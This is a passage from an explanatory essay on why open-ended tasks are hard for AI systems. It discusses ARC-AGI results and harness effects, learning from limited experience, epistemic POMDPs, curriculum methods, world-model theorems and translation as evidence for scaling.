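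This shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The small network had only one picture to learn, whereas a language model is trained on the same ideas in many contexts, which may make it more likely to share mechanisms across them. Unlike the other skull network, the Picbreeder one also grew gradually, was guided by people, and had no fixed goal. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper and do not claim that all gradient-based training has this effect, but they suspect that pursuing a single fixed objective is a large part of the problem. If they are right, the fixed goal that makes a task narrow also makes what a system learns from it harder to reuse.

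Kumar and colleagues give examples of odd behaviour in language models. When GPT-3 was asked how many things a person has who owns 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues accept that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractures may still be there. This is possible, since the trained network's image of a skull looked perfect too. But if fractures can exist without visible signs, good behaviour is not evidence against the hypothesis, and testing it properly requires looking inside large models.

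### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI grid puzzles to test how well a system learns from very little. The puzzles give an average of 3.3 examples each, from which the system must work out the rule. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, remove stray dots, or move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The answer must be correct in every cell. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry, so knowing a language or a school subject should not help.

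People find the ARC puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version scored 97% and 98%. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that untrained people can solve each puzzle, though not that a typical person can solve them all.

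Machines did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of its private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answer without first reasoning at length still do poorly on this version, and the first language models to make real progress were ones that do. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3, one of these reasoning models, scored 3.0% in May 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

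ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by playing. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

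The score depends on the number of actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each completed level it is roughly

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

where the human figure is the median among people who completed the level, and there is a cap on the credit for beating it. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, because a player might pass it by luck.

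This scoring makes very low percentages hard to interpret. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, which it could have got by completing only the first of five levels as efficiently as people do, in one game out of 13. The low score therefore meant that it made almost no progress in most games, not that it finished them slowly.

Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard, including those for intermediate models that Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

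| Model | Score in the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra did even better, scoring up to 99.9%, when it could use the memory features OpenAI had designed for it. In one such run, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

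### How much of the score was memory

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these features matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with them, compared with 7.8% on the official harness. The settings helped a great deal by either account, but this increase is nearly fivefold and OpenAI claimed a threefold one, so the 38.3% and 7.8% scores may not come from the same set of games.

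Astra's results show this more clearly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the scores come from different harnesses.

Neither setup is clearly fairer. People who play the games remember what they were just thinking and would presumably do worse if they had to rely on written notes, so OpenAI's harness seems reasonable for comparing models with people. The standard harness is better suited to comparing models with each other in one respect, because it is the same for all of them. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

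An experiment from before the launch shows why he draws the line there. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it, because the strategy the team had worked out did not carry over. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the grids and operate the controls, so neither was holding it back.

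### Whether the rise in scores refutes the view

On the face of it, the results contradict the claim that present systems learn much less from each experience than people do. Astra played games it had apparently never seen, received no instructions, and learned them in fewer moves than most people needed. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this a "meaningful step change", including in how efficiently the model learns.

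The main reply is that developers may have trained models for this kind of test. If a model can generate its own puzzles and a program can check the answers, developers can produce millions of them and train on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3, a Google model, referred in its reasoning to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the instructions had not mentioned them or named the test. Gemini 3 had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training, but this does not show how much of its score depended on it.

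A similar dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. It also reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre.

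Kamradt replied that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result may be isolated. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 showed broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones. This suggests that the progress was partly general and partly specific to the format, though two games are too few to say in what proportion.

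The foundation took precautions against narrow preparation. It scores models on private games that it deliberately made different from the 25 public ones. It considered any two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. These precautions make it hard to prepare for a particular game, but they cannot stop a developer from training a model on thousands of other games with hidden rules.

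Chollet's formula shows why this matters. ARC-AGI-3 starts counting actions when a game begins, but his formula also counts what the system knew beforehand. Return to the two learners and add a third, which has practised on so many similar courses that it starts with 70% of the solution. It picks up another 20% from the lessons and has only 10% left to work out. Its score is

(1 × 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.11

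This is lower than the slow learner's 0.16, even though the third learner needs fewer lessons than the fast one and would rank first by number of actions. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI trained Astra on, so they cannot tell whether it is more like the fast learner or the third one.

The count of actions also doesn't measure how much thinking a system does. Astra's 99.9% run on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. This is a crude comparison, but it shows that a system can manage with less experience by using a lot of computation. That is often worthwhile in open-ended work, because an architect can think about a design for another week much more easily than build another house.

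The results therefore rule out the simplest version of the view. A present system can learn the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game from very little play, at least when it can keep track of its earlier reasoning. Developers may still have needed an enormous amount of training to produce this ability, and it may cover only a limited range of situations. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed mechanics and goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The player has to discover a goal that somebody has already chosen, whereas an architect designing a house has no predetermined correct design to find.

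### Whether people only start with more

Another objection is that people are not especially efficient learners, and only seem so because they start with more knowledge. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by altering the pictures in a simple game so that players could no longer use various kinds of prior knowledge, such as what familiar objects look like and do. Some of these changes increased the time people needed to finish from about two minutes to more than twenty. Very general assumptions were especially important, such as that a scene contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

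Much of the human advantage in such games therefore comes from what players already know. A fair comparison with a system that starts from nothing would have to count the years of childhood in which players learned to climb ladders and open doors. Still, even the slower players learned far faster than early reinforcement learning systems.

The experiment also does not separate inborn knowledge from learned knowledge. Chollet thinks the inborn part is fairly small, because evolution passes on information slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He includes in it basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space, most of which people share with other animals. If he is right, people acquired most of the knowledge that helps them with a new game through efficient learning.

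Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a great deal of help with vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours, for example, already sees extremely well. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People still learn these reliably, so Sutskever concludes that they may have a better way of learning than present systems do.

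This is a good argument against a large inborn store of mathematical knowledge, but less good as a comparison with machines, because students of programming have usually had years of schooling and can already read, count and follow instructions. Sutskever replies that even a fifteen-year-old has met only a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining, yet understands what they know more deeply. The size of that fraction depends on what counts as data. A teenager has read far less text than a language model is trained on, but has also spent fifteen years watching, handling things and talking to people, and there is no agreed way to convert that experience into pages of text.

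Sutskever would like to build a system like a very bright fifteen-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would suit open-ended work better than one that has to practise every task in advance. It would still be limited by what its experience contains. If it designed houses and the families living in them never said what they thought, it would not find out which houses they liked, however fast it learned.

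## The view that acting in unfamiliar situations is harder than predicting

A fifth view is that open-ended tasks are hard because they require action, and acting in an unfamiliar situation is harder than predicting. A program that labels photographs has no effect on which photograph comes next, but a program that drives a car affects what its camera sees. If it steers slightly too far left, it gets a view of the road that careful drivers rarely have, so its training data contain few examples of how to recover. Its next decision is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the car even further from the situations it learned from.

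Developers can reduce this problem by letting the system practise recovering from its own mistakes. A second difficulty remains even when new situations come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can do perfectly in training and still learn a poor strategy for new situations.

### The robot zookeeper

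Their example is a robot that has to feed the otters in a zoo. It practises in a limited number of zoos and then goes to a new one, where it must find the otter enclosure. It can look through enclosure windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Or it can use an image of a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are but helps only if the robot reads it correctly.

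In training, the robot sees the same few maps again and again, so it learns to read them perfectly and finds the otters every time. Training therefore teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo, it will sometimes misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. Its training results cannot show this, because looking through the windows was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

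The map gives the otters' exact location, so strictly speaking nothing in the new zoo is hidden. But the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read this one, so in practice it does not know where the otters are. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. The robot's uncertainty is epistemic: it comes from limited data, not from chance. If the robot trained in enough zoos, it would read new maps reliably, and using the map would again be the better choice.

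An agent's best action often depends on how sure it is, because it may be able to look around or try something low-stakes first. This problem does not arise in ordinary classification, where a program that gets one attempt at labelling a picture should give the most probable label, whether the probability is 99% or 40%.

### The epistemic POMDP

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the rewards. If the agent can see everything relevant about its situation, there is always a best strategy that needs no memory and takes the same action every time it is in the same situation. If part of the situation is hidden, the task is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the best strategy generally needs memory because earlier observations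 contain clues about the hidden part.

Ghosh and colleagues showed that limited training turns the first kind of task into the second. Many environments are usually consistent with an agent's training data, D. Write P(M | D) for the probability that environment M is the real one, given those data. The epistemic POMDP is an imaginary game in which chance picks an environment according to these probabilities at the start of each episode, or complete attempt. The agent does not learn which environment it is in, and the environment stays the same until the episode ends. The objective is to find the strategy π with the highest value of

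J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) × J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is the total reward that the strategy can expect in environment M. This average equals the reward the agent should expect in the real test, as long as its initial assumptions about which environments are likely were correct.

Suppose the zookeeper's data leave ten equally likely interpretations of a new map, and eight of them lead to the enclosure the robot would choose. Using the map then has a value of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.95 for looking through the windows. Yet in each of the ten possible environments, the best strategy is to read the map the way that is correct there. An uncertain agent's best choice can therefore be a strategy that isn't the best in any of the environments it might be in.

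A strategy that is probably the best can still do badly on average. For example, a lever might add 1 point to an agent's score in 99% of the possible environments and subtract 200 points in the rest. Always pulling it is the best strategy in 99% of the environments, but it loses an average of 1.01 points per turn. An agent that tosses a coin each turn to decide whether to pull loses half as much on average.

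Adding the same amount of randomness to every choice is not a general solution either, because an agent needs to be random where it is uncertain and consistent elsewhere. Suppose an agent without memory has to pass ten forks in a maze, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right. It should pick a direction at random at the first fork and then keep turning the same way, which succeeds half the time. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each later fork, it succeeds only 19% of the time.

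### What the experiments found

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a task with several attempts. The agent saw a small picture of an item of clothing and had to guess which of ten labels was correct. It lost one point for each wrong guess and then guessed again, up to a total of 20 guesses. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly straight away or kept repeating the same wrong answer.

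Two simple changes gave better results. One version guessed at random after a first mistake, and another tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three versions did equally well in training, so nobody could have used the training scores to choose between them.

The loss from repeating a guess is easy to calculate. Suppose that, based on the data, there is a 64% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 36% chance that it shows a coat.

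| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 7.2 |
| Guess at random each time, with the best probabilities | 0.96 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

The second strategy works best when its probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36, so that it guesses "shirt" about 57% of the time. An agent that does not remember its earlier guesses cannot do better than this.

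For more complicated tasks, nobody can calculate the best strategy exactly, so Ghosh and colleagues developed an approximation called LEEP. It trains four agents, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The samples overlap, and each represents one possible environment consistent with the data. Training also penalises each agent for differing from a combined strategy. To form this strategy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four agents gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The combined strategy can therefore still choose an action that only one agent favours.

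The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a collection of video games that generate their own levels. They picked games where earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than in training. After training on 200 levels, LEEP did better on new levels than PPO, a widely used algorithm, in three of the games and about equally well in the fourth. After training on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO did worse on new levels than the random strategy it had started with. LEEP avoided this decline.

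These results date from 2021 and involve small agents, and Ghosh and colleagues described their method as a crude approximation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the same framework to agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and then adapt when they face the real task. It distinguishes this from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn others quickly. Those tasks really exist, whereas in the epistemic POMDP there is only one real environment, and the agent considers many possible ones because it doesn't know which is real.

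Procgen games are narrow tasks, since each has fixed controls and a score. The same problem should be worse in open-ended work, because limited experience leaves more possibilities open. The solution is also harder to apply there, because the formula requires a probability for every environment that might be the real one and a reward for every outcome, and a team planning a new research project has neither.

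### Choosing what to learn from

An agent with too little experience can seek more, but it has to decide which experiences to seek. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that researchers have concentrated on how systems learn from data and neglected how systems choose which data to learn from. They call this choice exploration. Their example is an assistant that hails taxis, buys products and recommends films. If it learns only from a fixed set of conversations, it will go out of date as products, events and language change. A fixed simulator has a similar limit, because it offers only the experiences its designers made possible.

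One proposed learning process has two loops. The inner loop trains the system on existing data, while the outer loop searches for new data or environments. Reinforcement learning has long involved exploration, but mostly within one environment. Even there, exploration can fail because an agent learns from the results of its own behaviour. Once it finds a fairly good strategy, most of its new data come from using that strategy, so it may never discover a better one.

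Jiang and colleagues claim that a system will become more and more general if and only if its exploration is open-ended. A system plausibly cannot keep up with a changing world without looking for new information, but the claim that open-ended exploration is enough is less convincing. It assumes that the system remembers its past solutions and keeps finding new challenges indefinitely, which are two of the hardest things to achieve. They also wrote in 2022 that work on leading language models was pursuing generality without exploration. That is less true now that developers use reinforcement learning, though people still design many of the training tasks.

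Research on open-endedness, which Jiang and colleagues associate with Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman among others, aims to create an endless supply of tasks. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, says that systems hit a "learning wall" when they have mastered everything in a fixed environment. An open-ended system keeps generating challenges that are both new and learnable. Novelty alone is not enough, because random numbers are always new but a system can't learn anything from them. Learnability alone is not enough either, because a system soon learns all it can from a familiar exercise. One open-ended system was Picbreeder, a website where people chose which pictures to breed.

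Samvelyan also describes a search for weaknesses in TiZero, a program trained extensively to play simulated eleven-a-side football. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's position, made small changes to the situations, and kept those in which TiZero fell furthest short of a reference program. It found serious tactical weaknesses, including some involving the offside rule. Even in a task as narrow as football, extensive training had left gaps that ordinary testing could easily miss.

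### How one method selects its tasks

A computer can generate endless mazes, but many will be too easy to teach an agent anything, and some will be impossible. One popular solution is to choose mazes with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible result and the agent's result. Impossible mazes have no regret because no agent could do better. Researchers usually don't know the best possible result, so they estimate the regret.

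Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates in *No Regrets*, using 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels the agent could solve only sometimes, so agents trained with them spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered.

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, selects levels by how often the agent succeeds. With the default settings, it works as follows:

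1. Generate 5,000 levels at random.
2. Run the current agent on each level for 2,000 steps, and record the share of attempts that succeed, p.
3. Give each level a score of p × (1 − p), and keep the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
4. Train the agent for 50 rounds. Each round uses 256 levels, half of them from the selected 1,000 and half newly generated at random.
5. Discard the selection and start again with the improved agent.

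The score multiplies p, the agent's chance of a success to learn from, by 1 − p, how much it could still improve. The score is 0 for a level the agent always or never solves, 0.09 if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, if it succeeds half the time. As the agent gets better at a level, that level's score eventually falls and a harder level takes its place. The training therefore gets more difficult without anyone planning the sequence.

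Rutherford and colleagues compared their method with several others on two versions of the robot task and two collections of small grid worlds. To measure reliability, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and compared the agents' results on the levels where each did worst. Their method did best on this measure. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average results across all levels, so the method mainly helped by making the agent fail less badly on difficult levels.

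The method applies only when each attempt either succeeds or fails and the environment does not behave randomly. If the task were to predict a coin toss, the agent would keep succeeding half the time, so the method would keep choosing that task even though there was nothing to learn. The method also needs many attempts that take few resources, and a generator that often produces valid tasks. Mazes meet these conditions, but business plans do not, because nearly all random plans would be nonsense and nobody could test thousands of them. Somebody has also already decided what counts as success in every level the method generates.

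### Whether a general agent needs a model of its world

Exploration would matter less if an agent could act well without learning how its surroundings work. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour does not require an internal representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have such a representation.

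The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the probability, P, that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- There are a finite number of situations, and the agent can see which one it is in.
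- The agent has at least two actions, can eventually get from any situation to any other, and faces rules that never change.
- It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- It can pursue any goal that consists of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate P with an error of no more than

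√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the maximum error in the agent's model is 0.25 when the goal length n is 10, 0.075 when n is 100, and 0.024 when n is 1,000. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate must have a fairly accurate model if it can do so for very long goals, with a maximum error of about 0.07 when n is 1,000.

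The proof uses goals that require the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. Its goal is either to turn left and then get the door to open at most 30 times in 100 presses, or to turn right and then get it to open more than 30 times. If the door usually opens, a competent robot will turn right. The threshold then rises to 31, 32 and so on. If the robot starts turning left at around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. To choose well at every threshold, the robot must contain this information in some form.

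The theorem does not apply to goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at all such goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. This fits the idea that longer tasks require a kind of knowledge that immediate tasks do not.

They also tested the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The model they recovered became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose randomly and to partly hidden environments. The estimates are less accurate for agents that choose randomly.

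Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. This supports the view that acting is harder than predicting. But they point out that an agent with an accurate model can, in principle, find good actions for any well-defined goal without further practice. On that account, acting is hard mainly because the agent's model is incomplete, which is the problem Ghosh and colleagues described.

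The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It assumes a complete set of situations, fixed rules and a definite test for each goal. These assumptions are close to Simon's criteria for a well structured problem. A system for open-ended work would presumably need a world model too, but the theorem does not cover how such a system could choose its goals or what else it would need.

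### Language models with memory

The agent that repeated its wrong guesses had no memory, whereas a language model can read a record of what it has already tried. After learning that "shirt" is wrong, it can guess "coat" without further training. *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes language models as agents that choose each action based on all their earlier observations, actions and rewards. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the best strategy generally requires memory. One could therefore argue that language models have already solved the problem. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this some support, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games and did better when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

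This is a good reason not to apply the 2021 experiment to present systems. But memory does not guarantee that an agent will try something different. Sutskever's example of a model that fixed one bug by bringing back another suggests that a system can have access to its earlier mistakes and still repeat them.

Variety matters a great deal when a system gets several attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of four will succeed 76% of the time. If all four use the same approach and fail in the same cases, the figure stays at 30%. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce sets of answers that were accurate overall but used different strategies. This increased the share of reasoning problems that the models solved in at least one of several attempts. Models can evidently learn to explore better,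 though these problems had a reward function to identify correct answers.

Memory is also less useful for the first attempt at something new. The zookeeper has to choose between the map and the windows before it has tried either in the new zoo. If it goes into the wrong enclosure, it can remember the mistake and try another, but it may not get that chance if the first one contains lions. Many decisions in open-ended work are similarly hard to reverse. A shop owner can rent a location for a season before signing a ten-year lease, but will only think of doing so if they realise how little they know about it.

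## The view that broad training and scale are enough

A sixth view is that open-ended tasks pose no separate problem. A shop owner who thinks of renting for a season before signing a ten-year lease has probably heard of someone who did that, and a system trained on enough stories about shops could have the same idea. On this view, developers need more varied data, more computing power and longer training tasks. They don't need to work out which methods, biases or principles of learning are missing, because a large enough system will pick these up in training.

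Supporters of this view can point to many failed predictions about the limits of language models. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, notes that critics have repeatedly said that some task was beyond language models, only for the next version to do it. As late as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

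### How predicting text teaches other skills

Pretraining reduces a language model's error in predicting each token. This error is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a web page explains that the French for "the cat is asleep" is "le chat dort". A model that can predict only that the last word is probably a French verb might give "dort" a probability of 0.05, for an error of 4.3 bits. A model that can translate might give it 0.8, for an error of 0.3 bits. Pretraining therefore rewards the ability to translate, even without a separate translation task.

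The same applies to any skill that makes some piece of text easier to predict. Knowing chess helps predict the next move in a published game, and knowing arithmetic helps predict the last line of a worked sum. A large collection of text also includes accounts of how people planned experiments, settled disputes and designed houses. The first view holds that solvers lack information about methods, and much of that information is in the training data.

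This also suggests why size matters. If one token in a million depends on knowing French, being able to translate reduces the total error over a million tokens by about 4 bits, out of about 3 million at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token. A small network can reduce its error more by using its parameters for other skills, such as grammar. A larger network that has already made the easy gains can improve further only by learning rarer skills, and a training run of 300 billion tokens would give it 300,000 chances to learn this one. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how a larger model can learn a skill that nobody aimed for.

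A prompt then gets the model to use the skill, without changing its parameters. The developers of an ordinary translation program fix the task in advance, so the program only has to estimate P(output | input). A language model estimates P(output | input, task), and the task description is text, like the input. If a prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then the most probable continuation after one more English sentence is a French one.

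### From GPT-2 to current translation systems

For decades, developers built separate systems for translation, first from dictionaries and rules, and later by training on sentences paired with their translations. OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early sign that such specialized systems might be unnecessary. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported that they had removed non-English pages from its training text, but later found that about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes. On BLEU, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 when translating French into English, while the best system that had learned without paired sentences scored 33.5.

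The next model, GPT-3, translated much better. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that it scored 21.2 from French to English with only an instruction and 39.2 with a set of examples in the prompt. The best dedicated system they had found scored 35.0, though they doubted that this was the true record. From English to French, GPT-3 scored 32.6 and the best dedicated system 45.6. GPT-3 was better at translating into English, which made up about 93% of the words in its training text. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* says its author knew of nobody who had predicted that models trained mainly on English would be able to translate.

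The 2023 report on translation's main annual competition was subtitled "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". The 2024 report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), had the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues found that human judges placed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. In 10 of those it matched or beat the professional human translation. From English to Estonian it scored 78.8 out of 100, compared with 83.1 for the human translators and 60.2 for the best-placed online translation service.

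Two competition entries beat Gemini at translating English into Chinese, scoring about 88 to its 84. Gemini came first at translating English into Maasai, a language of Kenya with little written text, but scored only 9.8. Many systems produced Swahili instead of Maasai. The human translation scored 9.6 and the annotators barely agreed with one another, so the Maasai ratings are doubtful too.

Developers' own tests show a similar pattern with newer models. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compares the team's translation models with general models and commercial services on four groups of tests. Other language models graded the results under two scoring schemes.

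| System | Type | Average, first scheme | Average, second scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General, reasons before answering | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General, reasons before answering | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General, reasons before answering | 89.9 | 82.2 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Built for translation | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| iFlytek Translator | Commercial service | 73.3 | 69.2 |
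| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 71.1 | 69.9 |

The small differences near the top mean little. When the Tencent team checked the first scheme against translation experts, it agreed with them about which of two translations was better in only 60% of cases. Professional annotators averaged 55%, so people would not have ranked the systems much better. The gap of more than ten points between the general models and the commercial services is more likely to reflect a real difference. Hy-MT3's main advantage is that it needs less computation, since it uses only 3 billion parameters for each token.

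Training for a particular task still helps. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere that shares its foundation with a general model, Command A+. On the 2026 competition's texts, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the translation model scored 83.6 and Command A+ scored 76.5. DeepL, a leading commercial service, scored 81.4, and Google Translate scored 68.2. On an older and easier set of texts, with a different scoring program, Command A+ scored very slightly higher than the translation model.

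Translation thus supports the view that broad training is enough. The ability to translate emerged as a by-product of general training, and general models eventually outperformed most systems built for translation. But today's general models are weaker evidence than GPT-2, because developers rarely publish their training data and may well have included translation exercises on purpose. Translation was also a favourable case, since it begins and ends with text and the web is full of examples. By contrast, few people write down everything that went into planning a research project, especially the plans they abandoned.

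### The bitter lesson

The best-known general argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern repeat over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes their approach. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and Sutton described similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and build systems that can make their own discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

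If Sutton is right, much of the effort to find the missing methods or biases by hand is misplaced. He opposed building in the content of what a system should know, but his argument allows for some learning algorithms being better than others. For example, researchers invented transformers, which learn more from the same text than earlier networks did.

The essay's examples are also all tasks where people had settled what counted as success before computation took over. Chess and Go have a winner, a speech recogniser either gets the words right or doesn't, and computer vision progressed on labelled pictures. The lesson is therefore well supported only for tasks that already have a score.

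### Task by task, or by generalising

Even if scale is the answer, developers still have to decide what to train on. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) distinguishes two routes. The task-based route trains a system on each task that people want done, while the generalisation-based route trains it on something broad and relies on it to handle new tasks with little or no further practice. Computers are an example of the first route, because they can process almost any input but somebody has to write detailed instructions for every new piece of software. Programs that mastered Go and StarCraft likewise did well only at games they had practised heavily. Ngo's examples of the second route are GPT-2 and GPT-3.

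Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is the main defender of the task-based route. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many AI services, each developed for particular tasks, could together reach superhuman performance across a wide range of complex work. This would not require a single general agent, because developing new services is itself a set of tasks that AI can increasingly take over.

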